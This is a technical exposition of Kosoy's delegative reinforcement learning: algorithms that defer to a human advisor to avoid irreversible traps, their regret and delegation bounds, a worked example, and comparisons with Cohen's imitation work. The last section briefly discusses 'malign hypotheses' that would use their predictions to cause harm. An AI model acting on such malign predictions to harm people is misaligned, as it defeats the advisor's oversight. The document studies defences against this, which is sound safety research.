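Michael Cohen, who later co-wrote the paper on asymptotically optimal agents, read the October 2017 result as much narrower than it appears. In a comment on Kosoy's post, he quotes an appendix where she assumes that all states are reachable from the starting state, since unreachable states can be discarded. Cohen objects that this might leave only one state, and that the theorem seems to apply only to ergodic MDPs, in which an agent can get from any state to any other. If so, the theorem would exclude traps, which would make the result pointless.

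Kosoy did not reply there, but the objection rests on confusing reachability from the start with ergodicity. In the mirror-image environments, the agent can reach the zero-reward state from the start but can never return. Kosoy's assumption holds because every state is reachable from the start, but the environment is not ergodic because it has a trap. Discarding states that no policy can reach changes nothing, because the agent could never have visited them. The line Cohen quotes also comes from a proof about corrupt states rather than from the main theorem.

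Some assumption about recovery is necessary beyond finite MDPs, as Kosoy's counterexample with the "commit" action shows. In the discussion of *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, she suggests requiring that, catastrophes aside, the advisor never stray too far from the optimal course, measured by the time needed to return to it. Another participant objected that returning is usually impossible in the real world. Kosoy answered that most actions that seem reasonable have no important irreversible consequences, so the assumption may hold approximately and give an approximate guarantee. Her answer is a judgement about the world, and she did not state a theorem for the approximate case.

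### An advisor who is unsure about the world

An advisor who never enters traps must in some sense know where they are. Kosoy calls this unrealistic for human advisors, and two corollaries in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* replace the advisor's knowledge with beliefs. The advisor assigns probabilities to the possible environments and is β-rational with respect to the average over them, updating as it observes more. The agent doesn't know these beliefs at the start. Each of its hypotheses therefore combines an environment with a possible set of beliefs and goals for the advisor. The agent's prior must also treat the advisor as calibrated, so that

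P(environment j | the advisor's initial belief is ξ) = ξ(j)

If the agent learned that the advisor initially gave some environment a probability of 90%, the agent would also give that environment 90%. Under these assumptions, a Bayesian agent's expected reward, averaged over the advisor's beliefs, approaches the most that anyone with those beliefs could expect.

An advisor in the mirror-image environments might be 90% sure that action a is safe. Given this belief, the best plan is to take a every time, which has an expected total of about 0.9. The agent learns to do the same, so it does as well as the advisor's belief allows. But if a is the fatal action, the agent gets almost nothing, and its regret against the true optimum is close to 1.

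The other corollary gives a stronger guarantee when experience can correct the advisor's uncertainty in time. If the environments the advisor considers possible form a learnable class, the agent's regret goes to zero in each of them. For example, an advisor who is wrong about which of two levers gives a reward wastes only a few pulls before finding out.

Kosoy argues that a designer can't reasonably ask for more, because nobody can guarantee success in environments that differ only after a fatal choice. From the advisor's point of view, building such an agent is the best available strategy. But calibration is a strong assumption. If the advisor is right only 70% of the time when it claims to be 90% sure, an agent that trusts it in the example above will be ruined in 30% of cases instead of 10%. The corollaries also apply only to β-rational advisors. In the discussion of *Value Learning is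 only Asymptotically Safe*, Kosoy says a similar result for sane advisors would be difficult in her MDP formalism, but she expects it to be possible in models where the agent sees only part of the state.

### The advisor as the standard of success

Because Plaut and colleagues measure the agent against the advisor, they can avoid most questions about the advisor's competence. In their 2024 model, the advisor follows a fixed policy π, which assigns one action to each input and need not be optimal. The advisor may be careless or badly informed, as long as its answers carry over to similar inputs. If μ(x, y) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action y on input x, local generalization requires, for all inputs x and x′,

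|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

For example, if μ(x, π(x)) is 0.999, L is 0.1, and the distance between x and x′ is 0.01, then the advisor's answer for x′ is safe on input x with a probability of at least 0.998. This condition limits how sharply the danger can change between similar situations, but not how dangerous the advisor's own actions are. The fixed policy also excludes an advisor who would answer the same input differently on different days, whereas Kosoy's sane advisor may choose at random.

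The corresponding guarantee is only that the agent will do nearly as well as the advisor. If the advisor has a one in 100,000 risk of causing a catastrophe at each step, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100,000 steps. An agent with zero regret then has a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe over the same period. After a million steps, the advisor's chance of survival is about one in 20,000, so even an agent that is certain to fail has almost no regret if regret is the difference between the advisor's and the agent's chances of survival. The logarithmic definition avoids this because it uses the ratio of those chances.

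Plaut and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that Kosoy's agent can approach the optimal reward even with a suboptimal advisor, because her advisor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. A weaker guarantee, that the agent will do about as well as its advisor, might be enough for a hospital that already accepts its surgeons' error rate, but it would not help where the advisor's own record is the problem.

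### What the agent must know about the advisor

Even when an advisor is reliable enough, the agent may need to know how reliable it is. Cohen raised this with Kosoy in 2021, in an exchange comparing her work with his algorithm for imitating a demonstrator. He asked whether, in her 2019 algorithm, the agent's chance of entering a trap would have no limit if the advisor had a one-in-a-billion chance of entering one. Kosoy confirmed this. The algorithm treats any action the advisor might take, however unlikely, as safe, so the agent could deliberately and often take an action that the advisor would take only rarely and by mistake.

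She thought the repair was straightforward as long as the advisor's probability δ of taking an unsafe action is much smaller than ε. The agent could then accept only actions that the advisor takes with probability well above δ, which would exclude the traps but keep the optimal action. However, she had worked out the details only for δ = 0.

Cohen wanted a bound on how much more likely the agent is than the advisor to act unsafely when the programmers know no limits on the advisor's error rates. Kosoy acknowledged that her best regret bounds require the designer to know ε and δ, or β in the earlier setting. A designer who doesn't know ε can assume a value that shrinks as the horizon t grows, but more slowly than 1/t. If the assumed value is 1/√t, an advisor whose true ε is 0.01 meets the assumption once t exceeds 10,000. The regret still goes to zero, but the designer doesn't know at what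 horizon the guarantee begins to hold.

Cohen's algorithm also has a parameter, but he pointed out that setting it requires a guess only about the prior probability of the truth, not about the advisor's chance of entering each of possibly infinitely many traps. Kosoy said her agent needs stronger assumptions because it has to achieve a nearly optimal result that the advisor itself does not achieve, while his only has to imitate the advisor well. In her rough comparison for β-rational advisors, the advisor's probability of an unsafe action is at most about e^(−β) per step, while her bound on the agent's probability over the whole effective horizon is about t^(2/3)/β. For t = β = 1,000,000, the advisor's risk is practically zero even over the whole horizon, but the bound for the agent is 1%.

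## An algorithm that delegates until an action is known to be safe

A sane advisor can show the agent which actions are safe, but only when the agent delegates, so the agent needs a rule for when to delegate. It must also find the best safe action itself, because the advisor may take that action only rarely. Kosoy's 2019 algorithm uses an existing method, posterior sampling, to search for good actions, and adds a safety check to determine when to delegate.

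Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, proved a regret bound for this method in repeated episodes of known length. At the start of each episode, their agent draws one MDP at random from its posterior belief and follows the best policy for that MDP until the episode ends. It therefore chooses each policy with the probability it assigns to that policy being the best, and has to solve only one MDP per episode. The idea goes back to a 1933 paper by Thompson, which is why many authors call it Thompson sampling.

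Falling into a trap once is tolerable for their agent because it starts fresh in the next episode, but Kosoy's agent has no next episode.

### The steps of the algorithm

The designer gives the agent a list of N hypotheses. Each one pairs a transition rule for the environment with a policy for the advisor, which gives the probability that the advisor takes each action in each state. The advisor's policy must be ε-sane for the environment it is paired with. All the hypotheses have the same states, actions and rewards, which the agent knows, and each starts with probability 1/N.

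For each hypothesis, the designer also works out a policy that is optimal in the long run and uses only actions that the advisor would take with probability above ε. Sanity guarantees that such an action exists in every state. Finally, the designer picks an interval length T and a threshold η below 1/N. A hypothesis stays live until its probability falls below η. The agent then proceeds as follows:

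1. At the start of each interval of T steps, draw one live hypothesis at random, using the current probabilities.
2. At each step, look up the action that the drawn hypothesis's optimal policy prescribes in the current state.
3. If the advisor would take this action with positive probability under every live hypothesis, take it. If that probability is zero under even one of them, delegate.
4. Observe the new state and, after a delegation, the advisor's action. Update the probabilities by Bayes' rule.
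5. Discard every hypothesis whose probability is now below η, and rescale the others so that they sum to 1.

If the agent discards the drawn hypothesis in the middle of an interval, then until the next draw it takes any action that passes the check in step 3, or delegates if none does. The environment does not reset between intervals.

Kosoy described an earlier version in a post, *More precise regret bound for DRL*. That agent also discarded a hypothesis if it recommended an action that the delegation routine would not perform. In the 2019 version, the agent just delegates in that case and keeps the hypothesis until the observations count against it.

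### Safety judged by what the advisor would do

In step 3, the agent checks only how the advisor behaves under each live hypothesis. It can do this without the transition rules or the advisor's help. A sane advisor never enters a trap, so if the true hypothesis is live and the advisor sometimes takes an action under it, that action is safe. Since the agent doesn't know which live hypothesis is true, it requires that the advisor sometimes take the action under every one of them.

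This can be stricter than safety requires. Suppose an action is optimal under one hypothesis and useless under another, where the advisor never takes it. The action is harmless under both, but the agent will still delegate until it has determined which hypothesis is true.

The agent does not have to see the advisor take an action before taking it, but it restricts itself to actions that it is fairly confident the advisor could take in that state. Vanessa Kosoy gave this description to correct Steven Byrnes, whose *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* first said that the agent basically restricts itself to actions it has seen the advisor take. The difference matters when there are many states. Suppose a building has 1,000 rooms, each with a red door and a blue door, and the agent's only two hypotheses are that every red door is deadly and that every blue door is. If the advisor walks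 through a single red door, the agent can use the red doors in all 1,000 rooms.

This is also why Kosoy's bound depends on the number of hypotheses, N. The number of states does not appear in her theorem, although Plaut and colleagues describe the bound as growing linearly with it. But the number of states can still affect the bound through N. If the deadly color could differ from room to room with no pattern, the list would need 2^1000 hypotheses, and the agent would have to learn about each room separately.

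### A worked run

The smallest useful example adds a third action to the mirror-image pair. Under hypothesis A, action a leads to a state with a reward of 1, and action b breaks the machine, after which the reward is 0 forever. Under hypothesis B, the effects of a and b are swapped. Under both, action c leads to a state with a reward of 1/2, from which the agent can still do anything. The advisor knows which action is good but takes it only with probability p = 0.05. Otherwise it takes c, so it never takes the fatal action. This advisor is sane for any ε below 0.05.

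Let hypothesis A be true, with T = 10 and η = 0.1. One possible run looks like this:

| Steps | Drawn hypothesis | Prescribed action | What happens | Probability of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | A | a | The agent delegates and the advisor takes c | 1/2 |
| 11–13 | B | b | The agent delegates and the advisor takes c | 1/2 |
| 14 | B | b | The agent delegates and the advisor takes a | 1 |
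| 15–20 | None, since the agent has discarded B | None | The agent takes a or c by itself | 1 |
| 21 onwards | A | a | The agent takes a by itself | 1 |

On the first step the agent draws A, which prescribes a. Under B the advisor would never take a, so the agent delegates. The advisor takes c, which has probability 0.95 under either hypothesis, so the agent's belief does not change. The same happens in the second interval with b in place of a. The belief changes only when the advisor takes the good action. That action has probability zero under B, so the agent then knows that A is true.

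Once the advisor has taken the good action, the agent never delegates again. The advisor takes it with probability p on each delegation, so the expected number of delegations is 1/p, or 20. The chance that the agent needs more than 60 is about 5%.

While it delegates, the agent loses half a unit of reward whenever the advisor takes c, which comes to 9.5 units on average. It can lose at most another 4.5 if it has to finish an interval without a policy, as in steps 15 to 20. At γ = 0.999 its regret is therefore at most about 0.014. An agent that always delegated would have a regret of about 0.475, and one that always took c itself, about 0.5.

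### Why the agent discards unlikely hypotheses

The value of the threshold η hardly matters in that run, because a single observation reduces the probability of B from 1/2 to zero. It matters when evidence builds up gradually. Suppose a lamp turns green or red after every c, and it turns green with probability 0.6 under A and 0.4 under B. Each green result multiplies the odds of A by 1.5, and each red result divides them by 1.5.

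Once green leads by six, the odds against B are 1.5⁶, or about 11.4 to 1. The probability of B is then 8%, which is below η = 0.1, so the agent discards B and takes action a, which it may never have seen the advisor take. Kosoy calls this a calculated risk. Here the chance that the agent ever discards the true hypothesis is at most 8%. With η = 0.01, the agent would wait for a lead of twelve, and the risk would be less than 0.8%.

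An agent that never discarded a hypothesis would avoid this risk but would have to delegate because of very unlikely ones. Even if B had a probability of one in a million, it would still block action a. The agent would keep delegating to settle a question it was already almost certain about, and would learn almost nothing each time.

### Why the delegations run out

As in Kosoy's proof for β-rational advisors, delegations become rare because each one reduces the agent's uncertainty on average. This uncertainty is the entropy of the agent's belief, which starts at ln N, falls on average with each observation, and can't drop below zero. If every delegation reduces the entropy by at least a fixed amount on average, the expected number of delegations is at most ln N divided by that amount.

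Consider a step on which the agent delegates because the prescribed action failed the check. Under the drawn hypothesis, the advisor takes this action with probability above ε. Under at least one other live hypothesis, it never does. Both have a probability of at least η, or the agent would have discarded them. Whether the advisor takes the action is therefore informative, and Kosoy proves that the average gain is at least

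η × ln(1 + ε(1 − ε)^(1/ε − 1))

The bound comes from comparing the advisor's probability of choosing the prescribed action under individual hypotheses with its average over the agent's whole belief. If the average is high, it is far from the probability under the hypothesis that blocked the action, which is zero. If the average is low, it is far from the probability under the drawn hypothesis, which exceeds ε. Kosoy sets the threshold between high and low where the two gaps are equally informative, which is at 0.0185 for ε = 0.05. In either case, hypotheses with a combined probability of at least η differ from the average by enough to give the bound.

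For small ε the gain is roughly ηε/e, where e is about 2.72. The expected number of delegations is thus at most of order

ln N / (ηε)

The agent may also delegate because it has discarded the drawn hypothesis and no action passes the check. Every action then has probability zero under some live hypothesis, so any action the advisor takes eliminates at least one of these hypotheses.

In the worked run, the expected number of delegations can be calculated exactly. Each delegation has a 5% chance of removing all the uncertainty, which is ln 2, so it removes 0.05 × ln 2 on average, and dividing ln 2 by this gives 20. Kosoy's bound is looser because it has to hold for every list of hypotheses. It is about 74 delegations if η is just under 1/2 and about 371 if η is 0.1, although the agent behaves identically in both cases. Kosoy notes that her argument resembles one that Russo and Van Roy used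 for ordinary Thompson sampling in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014), where there is no advisor and the information comes from rewards and other observations.

### An imaginary signal and its price

This argument has a gap. The entropy accounting is valid only if the agent's belief is the correct posterior given its observations. But when the agent sets an unlikely hypothesis's probability to zero, it departs from Bayes' rule, because nothing it has observed rules that hypothesis out.

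Kosoy closes the gap by analyzing an imaginary version of the environment that sends one extra signal. The signal is blank unless the probability of the true hypothesis falls below η, in which case it reveals that hypothesis and the agent becomes certain of it. When the signal is blank, the agent can infer that the true hypothesis is not among those below η, so under Bayes' rule it must set their probabilities to zero. In the lamp example, an agent about to discard B by mistake would instead learn that B is true.

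In the imaginary setting, the agent never discards the true hypothesis, so every action that passes the check is safe. The advisor's actions are also safe, so neither ever enters a trap. The bound on delegations also holds in this setting, averaged over which of the N hypotheses is true.

The real agent receives no such signal, but it behaves the same way until it discards the true hypothesis. It can discard hypotheses on at most N − 1 occasions before none are left. On each occasion, the chance that the true hypothesis is among those discarded is at most η, so the total chance of discarding it is at most η(N − 1). This is about 10% for two hypotheses with η = 0.1 or for 100 hypotheses with η = 0.001. Since regret never exceeds 1, removing the imaginary signal adds a term of order ηN to the regret bound.

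Lowering η makes a fatal mistake less likely but raises the bound on delegations. Kosoy lowers η as the horizon grows, so an agent with a longer future is more cautious. The designer has to choose the discount factor first, then set η and T to suit it.

### From few delegations to low regret

An agent that rarely delegates and avoids traps could still earn very little, for example by taking c forever. To bound the regret, Kosoy compares the agent in each interval with a policy that starts in the same state and acts optimally from then on. She splits the difference into a short-term part (the reward lost during the interval) and a long-term part (the value lost by ending it in a worse state).

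The weaker kind of regret uses the same comparison from the agent's current state, and so leaves out past ruin. Here the long-term part includes the damage the agent carries into the next interval, so nothing is left out. In the imaginary setting this damage is small. Neither the agent nor the optimal policy lowers the best achievable long-run reward, so the states they reach can differ only by the loss from a nonfatal error.

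Suppose such an error loses at most ten steps' worth of reward, as when a robot ends an interval at the far end of a detour. If the effective horizon is 1,000 steps and T is 100, about ten intervals matter. The long-term part is then at most about 100 steps' worth of reward, or a regret of 0.1, before constant factors. In general, the long-term part is of order t̄/T, so longer intervals reduce it. Here t̄ is the number of steps' worth of reward that a nonfatal error loses, averaged over the hypotheses.

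The short-term part arises because the agent delegates and because it sometimes draws the wrong hypothesis. To separate these causes, Kosoy introduces a comparison agent that follows the same algorithm up to a given interval and draws the true hypothesis from then on.

The comparison agent falls short of the optimal policy only when it delegates. The proof writes off the whole interval if this happens even once. The real agent draws the true hypothesis with probability at least η, so the comparison agent can delegate at most 1/η times as often. This gives at most about ln N/(η²ε) lost intervals, each of which costs (1 − γ)T, for a total of order

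(1 − γ)T × ln N / (η²ε)

The remaining loss comes from drawing the wrong hypothesis, which can happen even when nothing is dangerous. For example, suppose there are two safe levers, the advisor sometimes pulls each of them, and two hypotheses differ on which one gives a reward. The agent never needs to delegate. It draws a hypothesis, pulls the lever that gives a reward under it, and sees at once whether the hypothesis was right. If it was wrong, the agent may get no reward for the rest of the interval, but it will not make the same mistake in the next one.

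Kosoy turns this into a second information argument. Suppose that the agent would earn an average of 0.9 per step over an interval if it drew the true hypothesis, but expects only 0.6 given that it may draw a false one. The rewards it receives are then evidence about which hypothesis is true. She proves that the information gained is at least 2η times the square of the gap, which is 0.018 for η = 0.1. The total is again limited to ln N, so large gaps cannot last. Over the effective horizon, these losses add up to a regret of order

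√((1 − γ)T × ln N / η)

Both short-term terms grow with T, since a longer interval makes the agent stick with a bad draw for longer and makes each lost interval a larger loss. The designer has to weigh this against the long-term part, which shrinks as T grows.

### If the true hypothesis is missing

The proof allows for a small chance that the agent discards the true hypothesis, but it assumes that this hypothesis is initially on the list. If it is not, the outcome depends on how the list is wrong.

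In the worked example, suppose that a and b are both fatal, which neither hypothesis allows for. A sane advisor takes c every time. Both hypotheses assign c the same probability, so the agent's belief stays at 1/2 and it delegates forever. The agent comes to no harm, but it never learns to act without the advisor, and the bound on delegations no longer holds.

A different error, one shared by both hypotheses, is fatal. Suppose there is a second room with the same three actions, and both hypotheses hold that the good action is the same in each room. In reality, action a is good in the first room and fatal in the second. The advisor takes a in the first room, and the agent discards B. When the agent enters the second room, only A is live, so a passes the check and the agent breaks the machine. The agent delegates only when its live hypotheses disagree about the advisor, so an error they all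 share never causes it to delegate.

A single delegation in the second room could have exposed the problem, because the advisor might have taken b, which is impossible under A. But the algorithm has no good way to handle that observation, because Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. Kosoy allows the agent to do anything at that point, such as returning to equal probabilities, because in her setting it can reach that point only after discarding the true hypothesis, and the ηN term already covers that case.

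Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, analyzed plain Thompson sampling when none of the candidate models is true. They studied two levers with noisy rewards and two candidate models, without traps or an advisor. When the best lever differs between the models, the outcome depends on which model fits the rewards from each lever better.

If each model correctly predicts the payoffs of the lever it recommends, the agent's belief settles on one of the models, and which one depends on chance. Suppose that the levers pay 0.5 and 1 on average, and that two models are each right about a different lever but predict that the other pays 0. An agent that comes to believe the model that is right about the first lever pulls the worse lever almost every time, and rarely sees the evidence that would correct its belief.

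If each model predicts too high a reward for the lever it recommends, the rewards keep lowering the agent's belief in whichever model it currently favors, so its belief swings back and forth forever. Dai and colleagues show that total regret grows in proportion to time in this case, and also when the belief settles on a model that recommends the wrong lever. With noisy rewards, one model's probability will eventually fall below η, and Kosoy's rule would then discard that model. This would end the swings but lock the agent into the other model, which is also false. In an environment with traps, an agent that acts on a false model could do permanent damage in a single step.

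People disagree about how likely a designer is to include the true hypothesis in the list. In a discussion of Kosoy's research agenda, a critic suggested that the main difficulty may be finding the right set of hypotheses, and that a prior that makes an agent capable might not also make it safe. Kosoy answered that any highly capable agent needs a very rich set of hypotheses anyway and must already model people, so modeling the advisor adds little. Her reply concerns future agents with something like a universal prior, which covers every computable environment, while the 2019 theorem covers a finite list with equal starting probabilities. Plaut and colleagues make the more practical objection that the agent has to compute a Bayesian posterior, which they consider intractable without strong assumptions such as Kosoy's finite list.

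Adding candidate environments does not remove the assumption that the true environment is among them. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) make the same assumption in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, although they allow infinitely many candidates. Their agent hands control to a trusted advisor whenever the value it predicts falls below a threshold.

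## How regret and the number of delegations scale

In Kosoy's algorithm, the designer chooses the threshold η for discarding a hypothesis and the interval length T. Her 2019 theorem bounds the regret for every choice of η and T. With the best choice, the bound shrinks as the fourth root of 1 − γ, so halving the bound takes an effective horizon 16 times as long.

### The bound for any settings

Kosoy takes each of the N hypotheses in turn as the true one and bounds the average of the N regrets:

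average regret ≤ C × [ηN + t̄/T + √((1 − γ)T ln N / η) + (1 − γ)T ln N × (1/ε + A) / η²]

A is the number of ordinary actions, and the advisor's probability of taking some long-run optimal action is always greater than ε. C is an unspecified constant that is the same for every list of hypotheses. The discount factor must be close enough to 1 that, under every hypothesis, the long-run optimal actions are already optimal.

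The quantity t̄ measures how much a nonfatal error can lose. Under each hypothesis, the best achievable total from a state changes as the discount factor moves between γ and 1. The hypothesis's error loss is the fastest rate of this change over all states, and t̄ is the average error loss over the hypotheses. If a robot is ten steps away from a place where it earns 1 per step forever, its best total is γ¹⁰, which changes at a rate of at most 10. The error loss is also limited by how quickly the environment settles into its long-run behavior under the optimal policy. If the distance from that behavior shrinks at least as fast as F × λⁿ after n steps, and the longest cycle in that behavior has P steps, the error loss is at most F(1 + λ)/(1 − λ) + P. For F = 1, λ = 0.8 and P = 1, this bound is also 10.

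A second inequality covers delegations, again averaged over the hypotheses:

probability of more than K delegations ≤ C × [ηN + ln N × (1/ε + A) / (Kη)]

The first term accounts for the chance that the agent discards the true hypothesis. If it does, the proof doesn't limit how often the agent delegates, so the theorem bounds the probability of many delegations rather than their expected number.

### Where the exponent 1/4 comes from

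The regret bound has four terms, one for each way of losing reward. To compare them at long horizons, we set η = (1 − γ)^x and T = (1 − γ)^(−y), with x and y still to be chosen, and hold everything else fixed. Each term is then a power of 1 − γ, and a higher exponent means a smaller loss.

| Cause of the loss | Term | Power of 1 − γ |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding the true hypothesis | ηN | x |
| Nonfatal errors carried into the next interval | t̄/T | y |
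| Drawing a wrong hypothesis | √((1 − γ)T ln N / η) | (1 − x − y)/2 |
| Delegating | (1 − γ)T ln N × (1/ε + A) / η² | 1 − 2x − y |

With x = y = 1/4, all four powers are 1/4. No other choice does better, because the largest loss determines the rate, and if x and y were both above 1/4, the last power would be below 1/4.

An agent with an effective horizon of 10,000 steps would therefore have η around 0.1 and T around 10, leaving out the other factors. At 100 million steps, η would be around 0.01 and T around 100. The number of delegations grows like 1/η, which is (1 − γ)^(−1/4). When the horizon is 16 times as long, the agent delegates about twice as many times in total, but the share of steps on which it delegates falls to about an eighth of what it was.

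Since Kosoy scales her regret to lie between 0 and 1, the total loss over n steps grows like n^(3/4), which is sublinear but far from subconstant. Part of this loss comes from the risk of a fatal mistake. The proof bounds that risk by η(N − 1), so it falls only as fast as the normalized regret.

### From the average to the worst case

An average over ten hypotheses can hide one very bad result. It is the right measure for a designer who really considers all ten equally likely, but it does not say how the agent will do if a particular one of them is true. No regret can be negative, so a single hypothesis can account for at most the whole sum, which is N times the average. Kosoy's corollary uses this fact, together with the best settings, to bound the regret under every hypothesis on the list:

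regret < C × [N⁶ ln N × (1/ε + A) × (t̄ + 1) × (1 − γ)]^(1/4)

The corresponding bound on the average has N² in place of N⁶. The corollary holds once the horizon is long enough, namely when 1 − γ is at most (t̄ + 1)³/(N² ln N) times the smaller of ε and 1/A. For delegations, it gives

probability of more than K delegations ≤ C × [R + M/K]

where R is the bound on regret without C, and M is the fourth root of N⁶ (ln N)³ (1/ε + A)³ / (1 − γ).

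Suppose there are ten hypotheses and four actions, with ε = 0.1, t̄ = 10 and C = 1. The factors in front of 1 − γ then multiply to about 3.5 × 10⁸. For a worst-case regret of 0.1, 1 − γ must be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹³, which gives an effective horizon of 3.5 trillion steps, or about 112,000 years at one step per second. The corresponding settings are η = 0.001 and T = 1,100. M is about 587,000, so the chance of more than 5.9 million delegations is at most 20%. That many delegations would average about one per 600,000 steps of the effective horizon.

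If the designer accepts an average regret of 0.1, 1 − γ can be 2.8 × 10⁻⁹. The effective horizon is then 350 million steps, or 11 years at one step per second, and the number of delegations falls from 5.9 million to 59,000. The two bounds differ by a factor of N, which is 10 here. Offsetting that factor requires a horizon 10,000 times as long, because average regret shrinks with the fourth root of the horizon.

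The unknown constant C has the same effect. If C is 10, the worst-case horizon in this example is 35 quadrillion steps, and if C is 0.1, it is 350 million. Even 1 is not a neutral choice for C, which is the corollary's constant and can differ from the theorem's. At the settings above, the four terms in the theorem add up to 0.03, or 0.3 in the worst case. If the theorem's constant were 1, C would have to be about 3 to cover this example, and the horizon would be about 80 times as long.

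These figures therefore aren't estimates of how long a real agent would need. Comparisons between two cases are more informative, because C cancels. Going from 10 to 20 hypotheses makes the required horizon about 83 times as long in the worst case, but only about 5 times as long on average. Doubling t̄ or halving ε at most roughly doubles the required horizon. If a designer who doesn't know ε assumes it is √(1 − γ), the regret bound falls only as (1 − γ)^(1/8), so halving the bound takes a horizon 256 times as long.

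The bound is also very loose for easy problems. In the worked run with two hypotheses and ε just under 0.05, the agent's regret at γ = 0.999 is at most about 0.014. For the same problem, the corollary with C = 1 gives a bound of 1.2, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1.

### Why the agent must know its horizon

Learning theorists call an algorithm "anytime" if it works without being told how long it will run. Kosoy's algorithm is not anytime, because both η and T depend on γ. If the agent in the numerical example kept η = 0.001 forever, the bound on its risk of discarding the true hypothesis would stay at 0.9% however long it ran. Since that mistake could be permanently ruinous, the risk would add a fixed amount to the regret bound, and the guarantee would stop improving. An agent tuned for a much longer horizon than the one it faces may still be delegating to settle unlikely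 possibilities when most of the time that matters has passed.

In ordinary online learning, a designer who doesn't know the horizon can often guess a short one and restart the algorithm with a longer one whenever time runs out. The losses from the early rounds eventually become negligible. When there are traps, restarting does not help an agent that has already broken the machine, and the agent takes its largest risks in the early rounds, when η is high.

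### Earlier versions of the bound

Kosoy first obtained the exponent 1/4 for sane advisors in October 2017, but did not show how the bound depends on N, ε or the error cost. For infinite lists of hypotheses, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, she proved that the regret under each hypothesis goes to zero, but gave no rate.

That proof sets η and T to the same powers of 1 − γ as the later ones, but its delegation term is smaller because it applies the limit on delegations directly to the comparison agent, without the extra factor of 1/η in the 2019 proof. With these settings, the extra factor raises the delegation term from order (1 − γ)^(1/2) to order (1 − γ)^(1/4), the largest order that leaves the final rate unchanged.

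Kosoy's more precise 2018 bound already has all the factors in the corollary, including N⁶. The 2019 paper adds an explicit statement about the number of delegations and states the result in standard MDP terms.

For β-rational advisors, the comparable total loss over n steps is of order n^(2/3) when β grows in proportion to n. Over a trillion steps, this is 10⁸ units of reward, compared with 10⁹ for sane advisors, ignoring constant factors. However, a β-rational advisor requires more delegations, about n^(2/3) compared with n^(1/4) for a sane one. This is because its slight preferences take many observations to detect, whereas a single action by a sane advisor can rule out a hypothesis.

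The rates are much worse when the world is already in danger. *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* considers a danger that the best policy would end after τ steps on average, while each step until then brings disaster with probability δ. Leaving out constants, the regret is at most

max(δ/(1 − γ), 1) × (τ(1 − γ))^(1/4) + τδ

The factor (τ(1 − γ))^(1/4) is the agent's shortfall against a reference policy in an environment without the danger. Dividing it by 1 − γ converts it to a number of steps. If the agent spends that many extra steps in danger, the added risk of disaster is that number times δ, which explains the first part of the formula. The second part, τδ, is the risk that even the best policy has to take.

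A longer horizon can thus make this bound worse. With τ = 100 and δ = one in a million, the bound is about 0.1 at 1 − γ = 10⁻⁶, but 3.2 at 1 − γ = 10⁻⁸. For the regret to go to zero, the danger per step must also shrink. The danger does shrink in the example with the string of n binary digits. There, 1 − γ is n^(−6), so the bound is of order n^(−1/4), or (1 − γ)^(1/24). Halving it requires an n 16 times as large, which makes the effective horizon about 17 million times as long.

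### Could the rates be better?

Kosoy proves no lower bound, so an agent might be able to lose less than this. An example with two levers shows a limit on how much the exponent could improve. Suppose one lever pays 1 on 50.25% of pulls and the other on 49.75%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Both are safe, and the advisor pulls them at random, so the agent learns no more by delegating than by pulling a lever itself. After 10,000 pulls, even the best statistical test would pick the wrong lever 31% of the time. With an effective horizon of 10,000 steps, every agent's regret, averaged over the two possibilities, is therefore at least about 0.001.

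If the horizon is 100 times as long and the gap between the levers is a tenth as wide, the test is just as unreliable and the regret is a tenth as large. The unavoidable regret in the hardest such problem thus shrinks in proportion to the square root of 1 − γ. A bound that holds for every list of N hypotheses with the same constant, as Kosoy's does, therefore cannot have an exponent above 1/2. The best possible exponent is between 1/4 and 1/2. For one fixed list, regret can fall faster. In the worked run, the agent loses at most about 14 units of reward however long the horizon is, so its regret falls in proportion to 1 − γ.

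Kosoy has published a short argument that uses a sharper inequality from Russo and Van Roy to replace η with 1/N in the third term, which accounts for drawing a wrong hypothesis. This change alone does not raise the exponent, because the other three terms already limit it to 1/4.

The dependence on N has more room for improvement. In the building with 1,000 rooms and no pattern to the deadly doors, one delegation per room is enough if the advisor always walks through a door. But with 2^1000 hypotheses, the corollary's M is greater than 10^450. Kosoy expects that bounds in terms of the number of states and actions are possible, but leaves them for future work.

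Some growth with N seems unavoidable. In a 2021 discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about Cohen's imitation algorithm, a commenter describes a hard case with N hypotheses about a person and N risky decisions. At one of these decisions, all the wrong hypotheses lead to the same catastrophic action, and the agent can't tell in advance which decision it is. At each of the others, the right action would be catastrophic according to a single wrong hypothesis, while the rest agree with the true one. Every decision looks the same to the agent, so it has to ask each time, and the number of queries grows like N rather than ln N. Cohen agreed that his algorithm could do no better and said that his proven bound was worse. But he doubted that real problems look like this, since the first observations would rule out most wrong hypotheses.

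The argument is informal and concerns imitation, where the agent does not also pursue reward, but it fits Kosoy's result. Her limit on delegations is always above N ln N/ε, before constant factors, because η must be below 1/N.

In the same discussion, Kosoy sketches how an agent could ask less often if most hypotheses are harmless. She assumes the true hypothesis has a prior probability of at least q, and all the malign hypotheses (those that would use their predictions to cause harm) have a combined probability of at most m. There are two actions, and each hypothesis predicts one of them with certainty. The agent adds up the probability of the hypotheses that predict each action, leaving out any that have already been wrong. It acts alone if one action's total is more than m above the other's, since the malign hypotheses could not have produced such a lead, or if no remaining hypothesis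 predicts the other action. Otherwise it asks the advisor.

When the agent asks, the two sides have nearly equal probability, so the answer eliminates about half of the probability that remains. After roughly log(1/m) queries, only about m of the probability is left. The agent ignores hypotheses with a probability below q, so at most about m/q hypotheses can remain at that point, and each further answer eliminates at least one. For m = 0.001 and q = one in a million, this means about 10 queries in the first stage and 1,000 in the second, compared with up to a million in the commenter's hard case.

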